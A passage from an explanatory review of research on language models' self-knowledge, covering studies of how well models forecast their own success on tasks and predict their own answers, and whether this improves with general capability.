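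In a third experiment, models worked on 499 longer software tasks and made a new forecast after every step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others and sometimes did worse, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to do better.

In the first two experiments, the researchers had to switch off such reasoning, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before forecasting whether it would succeed. The results therefore describe quick forecasts and may underestimate how well a model could forecast with time to think.

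### Whether self-knowledge keeps up with general ability

If general competence brought self-knowledge with it, more capable models should know themselves better. Several of the studies tested enough models to check this.

| Study | What the models had to do | Some of the newest models compared | Did more capable models do better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Predict short answers | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B | Yes: GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself |
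| Lindsey | Detect and name planted concepts | Claude Opus 4.1 | The two most capable did best, but there was no strong trend among the rest |
| Barkan and colleagues | Forecast success on short tasks | GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Among Claude models, yes; among GPT and Llama models, no |
| Naphade and colleagues | Four tests of self-prediction | Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash Preview | No clear trend |
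| *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* | Hold a concept in mind on request | Claude 4.5 models | Larger models tended to do better |

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) asked models to predict whether they would find a question difficult, whether they would refuse to answer it, and what associations they would produce. The models generally did badly, and greater size or capability didn't reliably help here either.

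Self-knowledge rises with general ability in some tests and some families of models, but not reliably. In the tests by Naphade and colleagues, the older Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted a chosen word of its own answer 60.4 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so 42.6 per cent of the time. Llama didn't necessarily know itself better, because each model had different answers to predict, and a model with a more repetitive style is easier to predict.

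It is harder to say whether self-knowledge rises as fast as general ability, because none of these studies measures the two on a common scale. Overconfidence can also fall without any gain in self-knowledge. Suppose an old model and a new one both predict a 90 per cent chance of success on every task, but the old one solves 60 per cent of the tasks and the new one solves 85 per cent. Overconfidence has fallen from 30 percentage points to 5 only because the new model solves more tasks.

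The Claude models in the study by Barkan and colleagues appear to have made a real gain, since they also became better at telling which tasks they would solve and which they would fail. Most were still worse at this than several GPT and Llama models. The GPT and Llama models became more capable without steadily improving at these predictions, as one would expect if the ability to solve tasks and the ability to predict success can develop separately.

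A poor score on these tests doesn't by itself show that a model is below human level. Barkan and colleagues had no human results for comparison, but they cite work by Trent Cash and colleagues on trivia questions and hand-drawn pictures, in which language models could tell which questions they would get right about as well as people could, or better. The job offers are stronger evidence that models fall short of people. Someone who had watched a model fail half its jobs would probably put its chance of succeeding at the next one near 50 per cent, but every model's average forecast stayed above that.

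That shortfall might not be specific to self-knowledge. Other studies have found language models overconfident on many subjects, and a model that overestimates everyone's chances has a general forecasting problem. Researchers could test this by asking each model to forecast its own success and another model's on the same tasks, with the same records of past results. If a model was well calibrated about the other model but overconfident about itself, that would be clear evidence against the parity claim.

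Training on the particular skill also matters. Fine-tuning raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent, and Claude's base models could not reliably detect planted concepts until they had further training. The base models may have failed partly because they follow instructions poorly. But GPT-4o could already understand the questions, so its low initial score suggests that general competence had not given it all the self-knowledge it could acquire. The fine-tuned models did no better on most other tests of self-knowledge.

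The newest models in these comparisons date from late 2025, and more capable ones have appeared since. Barkan and colleagues warned that calibration could improve quickly, so their results may not describe current systems. Most of the criticism of the planted-thought test is based on results from Llama and Qwen models that were already older or less capable than the Claude models whose results it was meant to challenge.
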